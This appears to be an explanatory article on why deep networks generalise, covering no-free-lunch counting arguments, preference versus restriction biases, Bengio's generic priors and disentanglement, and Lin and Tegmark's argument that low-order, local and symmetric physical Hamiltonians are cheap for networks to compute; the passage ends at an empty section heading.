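# Deep learning's generic priors, the structure of the physical world, and why networks generalise

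## What is a prior in a neural network, and why does learning need one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings, and deep learning is the practice of finding good settings from examples. The function works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, layer k computes

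xₖ = σ(Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where x₀ is the input (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say), Wₖ holds the weights, bₖ holds the added constants, and σ is often just the rule "replace negative numbers with zero". The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and a deep network has several. The settings add up quickly. By the formula that Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give for counting them, a network with seven inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 units and one output has 15,120, and that is a toy by current standards. Most writers loosely call all of these numbers weights.

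The examples form the training set. One standard training set, CIFAR-10, is drawn from 60,000 tiny images, each with one of ten labels such as "cat" or "truck". A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, uses a random batch of examples at each step.

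The goal of learning is generalisation, meaning accuracy on cases outside the training set. Even a lookup table could reproduce the training labels. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on new cases and the error on the training set. A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a learner that flips coins gets about half the cases wrong on both the training set and new cases, so its gap is about zero. Good generalisation requires both a small gap and a low training error.

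A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some functions over others before it has seen the data. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, and the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) uses it similarly, for assumptions about the desired function that come before any observation. Even a good learner needs such assumptions and can't rely on the data alone, as a simple counting argument shows.

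### Why data alone settle nothing

Take yes/no functions of three bits. There are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, and a function assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, turn this into a breakfast problem: each bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not, and the learner has to predict whether it is tasty. Suppose the learner has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl and disliked them all. Only 110 and 111 remain. Of the 256 functions, four still fit:

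| Function | Value at 110 | Value at 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | no | no |
| Yes only if all three bits are 1 | no | yes |
| Yes only if the first two bits are 1 and the third is 0 | yes | no |
| Yes whenever the first two bits are 1 | yes | yes |

Whatever the learner predicts for the two unseen inputs, it is entirely right under one of the four functions, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one. Its average error across the four is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip. Trying a seventh bowl does not help with the eighth, because the two functions that still fit give different answers for it.

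Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the count for any size. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and at every unseen input exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each label. In their example, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two rules that fit these points are f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0, and f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, which sends 0 to 9. Almost anyone would guess the first rule, but the data do not favour either, so the preference comes from the person guessing.

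Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. If we average over all possible target functions with equal weight and count mistakes only on inputs outside the training set, every learning algorithm has the same expected error, which is 1/2 for yes/no labels. Cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and keeping whichever method predicts it best, therefore does no better on this average than anti-cross-validation, which keeps whichever method predicts it worst.

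How much this matters depends on the phrase "with equal weight". Sterkenburg and Grünwald object, as earlier critics had, that equal weights describe a universe in which every unseen label is a coin flip, so nothing can be learned and all learners unsurprisingly do equally badly. They think Wolpert needed to justify that assumption and never did. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies in effect that the equal weights are a tool for proving things, not a claim about the real world. On his account, a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is given.

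A weaker result holds without any averaging, so the dispute matters less than it seems. For any rule that turns data into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Every such learner therefore has a bias, which has to match the problems it faces if it is to predict well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the optimistic case that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks' biases match it, which is an empirical claim that counting can't establish.

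A learner can sharpen its bias through experience, but it needs some bias to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by treating each past problem as a single training example and applying the same counting argument to whole problems. Past problems alone leave every possibility open for the next one. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature has a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A creature survives a day only if its function returns that day's number unchanged. After selection on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors do no better than chance on a fourth number, unless some functions were already more common than others in the initial population.

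### Priors that exclude and priors that rank

The oatmeal learner can get its bias in two ways. One is to exclude most functions. Suppose it allows only functions that depend on at most one bit. There are eight of these (always yes, always no, and each bit or its opposite), and only "always no" fits the six bad bowls, so the learner predicts "no" for the other two. But if the truth is "yes whenever the first two bits are 1", the learner will never find it, even after tasting all eight bowls.

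The other way is to keep all 256 functions and order them, for instance by how many bits they depend on. This learner also begins with "always no". But when bowl 110 turns out to be tasty, it moves on to the next function that fits, "yes whenever the first two bits are 1", and gets 111 right.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, note that textbooks speak of restriction biases and preference biases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls preference biases, which rank solutions, "soft inductive biases" and recommends them as a general approach. His running example is a polynomial, Σ wⱼxʲ, fitted to data with a penalty of Σ γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the points lie on a straight line, many high-degree curves pass through all of them, but the line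 has the smallest penalty. If the points bend, the fit uses higher powers as needed. In his simulations, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as 2nd-degree and 15th-degree polynomials without it, on three problems of differing complexity and at every training-set size.

A network can have either kind of prior. A convolutional network, a common design for images, connects each unit to a small patch of the picture and reuses the same weights at every position, which excludes any function that breaks this pattern. Wilson points out that one could instead keep all the connections and only penalise departures from the pattern.

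For the most part, though, large networks exclude very few functions. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs arbitrarily closely, given enough hidden units. This property is called universal approximation. They noted that the theorem does not specify how many units are enough. It also does not show whether training will find the right weights.

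Capacity is a related idea: how many different labellings of a data set a class of functions can fit. The eight one-bit functions can produce only eight of the 256 possible labellings of the oatmeal bowls, so their capacity is low. Hornik and colleagues also showed that n hidden units are enough to match any values whatever at n distinct points. A network with as many hidden units as training examples can therefore fit every labelling of them. (Capacity is not simply the number of weights. The family of curves sin(αx) has one adjustable number, and by the standard measure its capacity is infinite.)

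Classical learning theory guarantees a small generalisation gap for function classes of low capacity, given enough data. Deep networks are so flexible that the theory gives no useful bound on their gap. If priors explain why these networks generalise, they must do so mainly by ranking the functions a network can represent.

### Three things that go by the name of "the prior"

Researchers who write about the prior of deep learning have at least three different rankings in mind, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

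One way to order functions is by how large a network must be to express them. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) distinguish what a network can express, how many neurons and weights it needs to do so, and how quickly training finds those weights. Their paper addresses the first two. Size matters because an arbitrary function can be far too large to store. There are 256 to the power of one million possible black-and-white photographs with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel, and an arbitrary function for sorting them into cats and dogs would need a separate probability for each. Even a yes/no function of n bits takes, in general, 2ⁿ bits to write down, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe once n passes 260. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of weights sort photographs well. These networks can express only a tiny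 share of all functions, but that share seems to include the useful ones.

Functions can also be ordered by how likely a network with random weights is to compute them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, define the prior P(f) as the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions get a far larger share of the settings than others. Mingard and colleagues worked with functions of seven bits, which have 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Training on 64 of the inputs leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit. A learner that picked evenly among those did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, as the oatmeal count would lead one to expect. Picking evenly among *weights* instead favours the functions that more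 settings compute. Madhow and Wang study a learner that draws at random from all weight settings that fit the data, to see how much generalisation is left when the training method contributes nothing.

The last way to order functions is by which ones training tends to reach. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, rather than sampling weights at random. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that different training algorithms reach different kinds of solutions, and that the choice of algorithm therefore changes which functions a given network can learn in practice.

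A model with two weights is enough to show how the three differ. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example pairs the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example.

- If cost means the number of non-zero weights, the cheapest solutions are (2, 0) and (0, 2).
- If one draws both weights evenly between −2 and 2 and keeps the pairs that fit, every point on the line between those two solutions is equally likely.
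- Gradient descent from (0, 0) pushes both weights up equally and stops at (1, 1).

For the input (1, 0), the simplest solutions output 2 or 0, the random one can output anything in between, and the trained one outputs 1. The trained answer follows from a general result, recounted by Sterkenburg and colleagues, that SGD on a linear model with at least as many weights as examples finds the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Real networks are not linear, and their three orderings may agree much better than these do, but a result about one ordering does not by itself establish the same result for the others.

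### The question as it stood in 2017

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) write in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that researchers believe deep networks generalise because they incorporate good generic priors, meaning assumptions not made for any particular task. They cite Lin and Tegmark's suggestion that these priors are well suited to the physical world. But they add that the priors are "not restrictive enough to rule out memorization", so a network can also fit its training examples one by one, without using any pattern they share.

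They could support the third claim with universal approximation, but that concerns only what a network could express with some setting of its weights, which training might never reach. So they defined effective capacity as the set of functions that a given network and training procedure can reach on at least one data set. They noted that even this set seemed too large for the traditional theory, since trained networks had recently turned out to fit pure noise.

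The three claims are compatible. "Restrictive" describes priors that exclude functions. A prior that only ranks functions can allow every memorising function but rank them all low, so that a network learns a shared pattern when there is one and memorises the examples separately when there isn't. If priors work this way, the claim about physics has to be about the ranking. Lin and colleagues based their argument for it on what a network can express with few parameters, and did not address what training finds.

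## Which general assumptions about the world does representation learning build in?

Before the debate of 2017, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) had already listed ten generic priors, or general assumptions about the world, in *Representation Learning*. They expected these to help with hard tasks such as vision and language. A representation is the description of an input that one layer of a network passes to the next, for instance a list of edges instead of a list of pixels. They found it convenient to state general assumptions as properties that a good representation should have.

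### The ten assumptions

The most basic assumption is smoothness, which means that similar inputs usually have similar outputs. For example, a photograph of a mug still shows a mug if one pixel becomes slightly brighter. Nearly all learning methods assume this.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that several separate factors produce the data. In a photograph, these include the light sources, the objects' shapes and their surface materials. What a learner learns about one factor should mostly hold when the others change. For example, shadows follow the same rules on mugs and on chairs. The factors also form a hierarchy, in which edges make up simple shapes, shapes make up parts, and parts make up a person.

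Two of the ten assumptions are about shared factors. One is that different tasks depend on some of the same factors, so an edge detector that helps to find people also helps to find cars. The other is that the factors that explain how inputs vary also explain much of how labels vary, so a learner can benefit from unlabelled photographs.

Real inputs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. If we rotate or shrink a handwritten 4, the image moves along a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel patterns. Different categories lie on separate manifolds with nearly empty space between them. For example, averaging a photograph of a cat with one of a truck gives a double exposure that hardly any real photograph resembles.

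Coherence in time and space means that neighbouring moments and places tend to share content. Successive frames of a film, for example, usually show the same object. Sparsity means that only a few of the possible factors matter for any one input. Whisker length matters in pictures of cats but in almost no others. The last assumption is that, at the right level of description, factors depend on one another in simple and often linear ways. A ball's next position is its current position plus its velocity times the elapsed time, but the pixels in one frame of a film of the ball are related to those in the next in a far more complicated way.

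Bengio and colleagues did not derive this list from anything deeper, though they remarked that many laws of physics show such simple dependencies.

### Why smoothness is not enough

A learner that relies only on smoothness generalises locally, meaning that its answer for a new input depends mostly on the training examples nearby. The plainest case is a method that lets the nearest examples vote. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, argued that decision trees and many kernel machines have the same limitation. A kernel machine with the common Gaussian kernel computes

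f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²),

where the xᵢ are training examples. Each example adds a hump or a dip of width roughly σ around itself, and far from all the examples the function just returns the constant b.

The number of examples a local learner needs grows in proportion to the number of ups and downs in the target function. This is manageable for a single wiggly curve, but the ups and downs can multiply with every added factor. If a label depends on the interaction of ten factors with five settings each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and a local learner may need an example close to every one.

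The worst case is the parity function, which indicates whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so all 20 nearest neighbours of a 20-bit string have the opposite label, and a vote among them is always wrong. The number of examples a Gaussian kernel machine needs to reach a given error rate on parity grows exponentially with the number of bits, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

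Bengio concluded that a function is difficult to learn because of the number of variations it has, and that the number of input dimensions matters only by affecting that number. He also conceded that if the variations follow no common regularity, no algorithm will do much better than a local one. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, any improvement over a local algorithm has to come from an assumption that happens to be true.

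### Counting regions

A distributed representation describes an input by many features at once, each shared by many inputs. Suppose each of twenty yes/no features compares a weighted sum of the input's numbers with a threshold. Each feature then divides the input space in two along a flat boundary. If an input has at least twenty numbers, the boundaries can cross so that every combination of answers occurs somewhere, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 regions. With exactly twenty numbers per input, the features take 20 × 21 = 420 numbers to store. A method that stores one prototype per region needs 1,048,576 prototypes of twenty numbers each, or about 50,000 times as many numbers.

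With fewer inputs the advantage shrinks. In a plane the boundaries are lines. The nth line crosses the earlier ones in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into n pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions. (Bengio illustrates the same limit with three lines, which give seven regions and not eight.) In general, n features of d inputs separate at most

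C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For twenty features of ten inputs the maximum is 616,666. In the plane, the twenty lines take 60 numbers and 211 prototypes take 422, so the saving is only about sevenfold.

A network that can tell the regions apart may still be unable to label them correctly. If the last layer takes a weighted sum of the twenty features, it has only 21 numbers to adjust, so it cannot produce most labellings of the million regions, including the parity of the features. But what it learns about a feature in regions with training examples carries over to regions without any. This helps if the features contribute more or less separately to the answer, and can hurt otherwise. The number of regions therefore helps explain generalisation only when combined with the assumption about separate factors.

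Depth adds another kind of re-use, because later features can build on earlier ones. Consider the product (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄)…(x₃₉ + x₄₀). Computing it in stages takes 20 additions and 19 multiplications. Expanded into a sum of products, it has 1,048,576 terms, which repeat many of the same pieces. Bengio used polynomials like this to show how a shallow computation can lose this re-use. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* describes the same effect in networks, where a layer can map different parts of its input space to the same output, so that all later layers treat those parts alike. For some functions, deep networks provably need far fewer units than shallow ones, but Bengio noted that the proofs do not show that vision or language is among those functions.

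### What designers could enforce

Some of the ten assumptions are built into the architecture. Stacking layers allows a hierarchy. Using the same features for several tasks, with separate outputs, builds in shared factors, and a linear last layer builds in simple dependencies. Units whose output is exactly zero over a wide range of inputs make sparse representations easy to produce.

Other assumptions enter through the training objective. Penalising features that change from one frame to the next can encourage coherence in time, and penalising features that respond to small changes in the input can produce sparsity. Some autoencoders (networks that learn to compress an input and then reconstruct it) explicitly use manifolds.

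The order of training built in the assumption that inputs and labels share factors. In the method that revived deep networks in 2006, researchers first trained each layer on unlabelled inputs, then trained the whole network on the labelled task. Bengio reports that pre-trained networks made fewer errors on new cases than networks without pre-training, even when their training error was equal. This is decent evidence for the assumption, although pre-training tended to hurt networks that were too small.

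Nobody knew how to make a network separate the factors. A deep network can represent edges, parts and objects, but its layers don't have to correspond to them, or its features to individual factors. Bengio and colleagues asked what training objective would achieve this separation, but left the question open.

The list also gives no bound on error. Bengio expected a compact description of the target function to need fewer examples because it has fewer parameters to tune. But training may not find that description, and the classical bounds are no use for networks this flexible. Having many regions can even hurt generalisation, because a network that separates a million regions can also give them arbitrary labels if its later layers are large enough.

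### Disentangling and its impossibility result

Bengio and colleagues called the separation of factors disentangling. In the usual informal definition, a change in one true factor should change only one feature of the representation. Making features insensitive to irrelevant changes throws information away, whereas a disentangled description of a photograph keeps the lighting but stores it apart from the shapes. Bengio and colleagues preferred disentangling because one cannot know in advance which factors a later task will need.

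Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone is not enough to learn a disentangled representation. For example, suppose the size s and the hue h of an object vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Define two new quantities, (s + h)/√2 and (s − h)/√2. These are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and determine s and h exactly. A model that generates images from the new pair therefore produces the same images, equally often, as one that generates them from size and hue. Yet changing the size alone changes both new quantities. The theorem shows that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data.

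Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds. All the methods compress an image into ten numbers and push them towards statistical independence. The method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, the method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. Higher scores did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task, but this is weak evidence against disentangling because few of the models had achieved it.

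The theorem shows that the independence of the factors is too weak an assumption by itself, but it does not refute the ten assumptions. Locatello and colleagues suggested structure over time, another item on the list, as a promising addition. Recent work has added conditions on how factors produce an image. According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), the factors can be recovered without labels if each one changes the data in a direction at right angles to the others, given suitable statistics.

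*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the image changes roughly in proportion to the factors. This rules out most of the scramblings and leaves little more than rotations, such as the one that turns size and hue into their sum and difference. If the factors are also independent and do not follow bell curves, independent component analysis, a standard technique, can undo the rotation.

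In their tests, an ordinary autoencoder followed by this technique averaged 0.65 on a measure of how far each learned number encodes a single factor, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method and 0.39 for the autoencoder alone. But on the one data set of real photographs, a specialised method scored higher, by 0.51 to 0.44. Nelson and colleagues also used the true factors to choose the training settings, so the selection problem of 2018 remains.

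They did find a practical benefit. They trained classifiers on microscope images of cells to detect whether an experimenter had disrupted a gene, and tested them on plates the classifiers had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the score rose from 0.663 to 0.705, where 0.5 is chance, but rescaling the features alone had already raised it to 0.690.

### Factors in trained networks

Labels can take the place of some of these conditions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that the label probabilities depend on the factors through simple weighted sums, much as in the last of the ten assumptions. They prove that if a network has at least as many features as there are independent directions in which the factors affect the label, the best possible classifier represents the relevant factors linearly. With fewer features, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a simulation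 with eight such directions, nonlinear networks beat linear ones with two, four or six features, and the difference vanished at eight. A linear representation can still mix the factors, but under further conditions, sparsity makes it possible to recover each one. These theorems describe the best possible classifier, which training may not reach.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict sequences that five hidden processes generated together. Each symbol stood for one combination of the five outputs, and nothing in the data revealed that there were five. Tracking all combinations of hidden states jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in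 the network's activity. Wider networks, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, so that tracking the factors separately lost useful information. The networks' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded, and the networks recovered the lost accuracy. This looks like a real bias towards representing factors separately that was not built into the objective, at least on artificial data built from such factors.

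Image models trained on natural photographs show a weaker version of the pattern. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study what a representation needs for a linear classifier to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. They prove that, for yes/no concepts, if retraining on a different sample must not change the answers, the representation has to be a sum of one vector per concept, with the directions for different concepts at right angles. Conversely, given such a representation and twenty concepts, a classifier can get all 1,048,576 combinations right after training on one reference image and twenty others that each differ from it in a single concept. The 2012 list lacked this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that the representation already has the ideal form.

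Real models only partly match the ideal. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three widely used families of image models, a sum of one vector per concept accounted for 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models closer to the ideal did better on unseen combinations of concepts, although this is only a correlation.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good performance implies well-separated factors. They studied tiny networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into a colour, so that each network draws a single picture. Some networks had evolved through open-ended search in an experiment called Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, including a skull. The outputs matched, but the trained networks' internal representations of the picture's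 parts were fragmented and mixed together, while those in the evolved networks were largely separate. They suspect that this mixing harms large models wherever training data are scarce. Their experiment cannot test this, because each picture covers every input its network will ever receive.

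## Why might the laws of physics make real-world functions cheap for a network?

Bengio and colleagues gave no reason why the world should satisfy their ten assumptions, and Lin and colleagues look for one in physics. They begin with the cat and dog photographs, which have n = 1,000,000 pixels, each with v = 256 possible brightness values. An arbitrary classifier would need vⁿ = 256^1,000,000 separate probabilities. That number has 2,408,240 digits, and they put the number of atoms in the universe at only about 10⁷⁸. They call the success of ordinary networks a "swindle" because a network seems to replace vⁿ with something like v × n, which is 256 million here, times some constant.

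The swindle can't work for most functions, so the functions that people want networks to compute must be unusual in the same way as those that small networks can compute. Lin and colleagues argue that the laws of physics explain this match. In his 2016 lecture *Connections between physics and deep learning* (Tegmark, 2017), Tegmark says of the match, "I don't think it is a coincidence".

### From labels to energies

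A classifier has to output p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. It is hard to say anything general about how this depends on y, because "cat" is not a number and cannot appear in a polynomial. The reverse probability p(x|y), the chance that a photograph of a cat looks exactly like x, is more promising, because a physical process involving light, fur and a lens produced the photograph. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

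p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_z p(x|z) p(z),

where p(y) is how common the label is and the sum runs over all labels z. Now define

H_y(x) = −ln p(x|y) and μ_y = −ln p(y).

Physicists call H the Hamiltonian, their name for the energy of a system as a function of the state of its parts. In a system at a steady temperature, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−energy/temperature), so minus the logarithm of the probability is the energy, up to a choice of units and a constant. An improbable picture of a cat is a high-energy one. In this notation Bayes' theorem becomes

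p(y|x) = e^(−[H_y(x) + μ_y]) / Σ_z e^(−[H_z(x) + μ_z]).

The right-hand side is a softmax, which exponentiates every number in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results. Most classifiers already end with one. If the earlier layers can compute the Hamiltonian for each label, the last layer can produce the exact probabilities just by flipping the signs, subtracting the constants μ_y (its biases) and applying the softmax.

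Suppose that four fifths of the photographs show cats, and that for one photograph H_cat = 10 and H_dog = 8. The constants are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, so the totals are 10.22 and 9.61. The softmax gives 35% for cat and 65% for dog. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the totals. Anything that adds the same amount to both Hamiltonians, such as camera noise, cancels, so a network can classify correctly without computing either Hamiltonian in full.

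Tegmark points out another advantage of taking logarithms. When several things influence an image independently, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms of those probabilities add. A Hamiltonian therefore tends to be a sum of many separate contributions, like the energy of a physical system.

So far this is only Bayes' theorem in physics notation, and it holds for any data. It makes classification easier to compute only if H is easy to compute.

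### Multiplying with four neurons

The Hamiltonians that Lin and colleagues consider are polynomials, which one can compute using only addition and multiplication. Every layer of a network already adds, since it takes weighted sums, but the network needs its nonlinear function σ to multiply.

If σ is smooth, its Taylor expansion near zero is

σ(t) = σ₀ + σ₁t + σ₂t²/2 + σ₃t³/6 + σ₄t⁴/24 + …,

where σ₀ is its value at zero and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are its successive derivatives there. In the sum σ(t) + σ(−t), the odd powers cancel and leave 2σ₀ + σ₂t² plus terms of fourth order and higher. Take this sum at t = u + v and subtract the same sum at t = u − v. The constants cancel too, and since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv,

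[σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(−u+v)] / (4σ₂) ≈ uv.

The formula uses σ four times, so it takes four hidden neurons. It fails if σ₂ is zero, as it is for the popular logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), but adding a bias to the inputs moves the expansion to a point where σ₂ is not zero.

With σ(t) = eᵗ, all the derivatives at zero equal 1. For u = v = 0.1, the four neurons give 1.221403 + 0.818731 − 1 − 1 = 0.040134, and a quarter of that is 0.010033, a third of a percent above the correct answer of 0.01. The relative error is roughly (u² + v²)/6, which shrinks with the inputs. To multiply larger numbers, the network can first scale them down by a small factor λ and then divide the result by λ². Both steps only change the weights. For 3 × 5, the gate outputs 15.0085 with λ = 0.01 and 15.000085 with λ = 0.001.

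The extra accuracy comes entirely from the weights, and the number of neurons stays at four. A given polynomial takes a fixed number of multiplications, so a network of fixed size can approximate it to any accuracy. Lin and colleagues estimate that this takes slightly more than four neurons per multiplication, because some neurons only pass numbers on to later layers. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, proved that for any polynomial on a bounded range, and any σ whose Taylor coefficients are non-zero up to the polynomial's degree, the same finite number of neurons is enough for any accuracy. A single hidden layer is enough, though it may have to be much larger than a deep network.

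Universal approximation guarantees less than this, because it lets the network grow without limit as the required error shrinks. For general functions, the network does have to grow. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) considers all functions that obey a given limit on how fast they change. With the usual choices of σ, the worst-case error of a fixed-size network on this class stays above some positive value, however large the weights. With ten inputs and a fixed number of layers, halving the worst-case error takes about a thousand times as many weights.

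The multiplication gate's weights grow as it becomes more accurate, but each weight needs only about one more digit for each further digit of accuracy. In the example, the output weights are 1/(4λ²), which is 2,500 for λ = 0.01 and 250,000 for λ = 0.001. Polynomials therefore need few digits in the weights as well as few neurons. Li and colleagues also construct a special σ, part of which is a triangular wave, that lets a fixed-size network approximate every function in their class. With ten inputs, however, each halving of the error multiplies the number of digits in that network's weights by about a thousand.

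Lin and colleagues concede that training cannot produce arbitrarily large weights, but note that a scaling factor 1/λ of about 10 already works reasonably well. A more awkward problem is that the gate fails with ReLU, one of the most common choices of σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, σ(t) + σ(−t) is |t|, so for positive u and v the four neurons compute twice the smaller number instead of their product. Scaling the inputs down doesn't help, because ReLU has the same sharp corner at zero at every scale. Rolnick and Tegmark confirm that their theorem is false for ReLU networks, which have to build curves out of straight pieces and need more of them as the error shrinks. For the curve x², reducing the error a hundredfold takes ten times as many pieces. The fixed-size result therefore applies to smooth networks, though a ReLU network can still approximate a simple polynomial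 well enough for most purposes.

If the inputs are bits, one neuron can multiply any number of them. The product of three bits is 1 only if their sum is 3, so a logistic neuron that computes σ(20 × (sum − 2.5)) outputs 0.99995 when all three are 1 and at most 0.00005 otherwise. But every function of n bits is a polynomial with up to 2ⁿ terms. Parity, the worst case for local learners, has all of these terms except the constant when the bits are 0s and 1s. So a Hamiltonian must have few terms, or few distinct coefficients, for a small network to compute it.

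### Low order, locality and symmetry

Physics enters the argument here. Lin and colleagues point to three properties that keep physical Hamiltonians small.

The first is low polynomial order. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, and physical Hamiltonians usually have degree 2 to 4. The energy of a weight on a spring is quadratic in its position and momentum. According to Tegmark, the Hamiltonian for light is also quadratic, the one for fluids is cubic, and the one for the standard model of particle physics has degree 4 because of the Higgs particle. This is partly because any smooth energy curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point. The energy of a pendulum, for example, involves a cosine, but at ten degrees from the vertical the quadratic approximation is only 0.25% off. Another reason is that when many small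 independent effects add up, the total tends to follow a bell curve, which is e to the power of a quadratic.

Even a low-order polynomial can have too many coefficients to be practical when its input is an image. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. For a megapixel image, this is about 500 billion at degree 2 and 4 × 10²² at degree 4.

Locality removes nearly all of these coefficients. Things directly affect only what is next to them, so the coefficient for any product of distant variables is zero. For example, a black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in which only horizontal and vertical neighbours interact has 1,998,000 neighbouring pairs. Lin and colleagues show that at most 2² = 4 neurons per pair are enough, or about eight million in all, whereas an arbitrary function of these pixels has 2^1,000,000 coefficients. Distant pixels can still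 depend on each other, because each pixel can influence the next until a long line of them is the same colour.

Symmetry then makes many of the remaining coefficients equal. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so the coefficient that links two neighbouring pixels in one corner of a picture should match the one in the opposite corner. Convolutional networks build in this assumption by using the same weights at every position. Sharing weights reduces computation as well as the number of parameters. A general linear map between million-pixel images takes a trillion multiplications, but one that treats all positions alike takes about 20 million with a fast Fourier transform.

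Lin and colleagues combine the three properties in an example about sound. A microphone measures the air pressure at n successive moments, x₁ to xₙ. For n = 1,000 the number of parameters falls as follows:

| Assumption about the Hamiltonian | Parameters | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit |
| Quadratic | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Quadratic, and only neighbouring moments interact | about 2n | about 2,000 |
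| The same, and identical at all times | 3 | 3 |

The 501,501 parameters consist of one constant, 1,000 coefficients for single variables and 500,500 for squares and products. The 2,000 are for 1,000 squares and 999 products of neighbours. (This leaves out the 1,000 single variables, although the final 3 includes a coefficient for them. Tegmark drops it in his lecture and ends with 2.) What remains at the end is

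H = a Σxᵢ + b Σxᵢ² + c Σxᵢxᵢ₊₁.

Tegmark introduces the example as a way to tell people's voices apart, but three parameters are too few for that. This Hamiltonian describes a steady hiss. Changing a, b and c changes its average level, its loudness and how muffled it is, but never gives it a pitch. A voice at 100 cycles per second, recorded at a compact disc's 44,100 samples per second, repeats every 441 samples, so a model of it has to link samples that far apart. If every sample can interact with the 441 before it, symmetry reduces the count to 443 parameters. That is still less than a thousandth of 501,501, so the counting argument holds even though interactions are no longer limited to nearest neighbours.

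### Hidden variables and scrambled views

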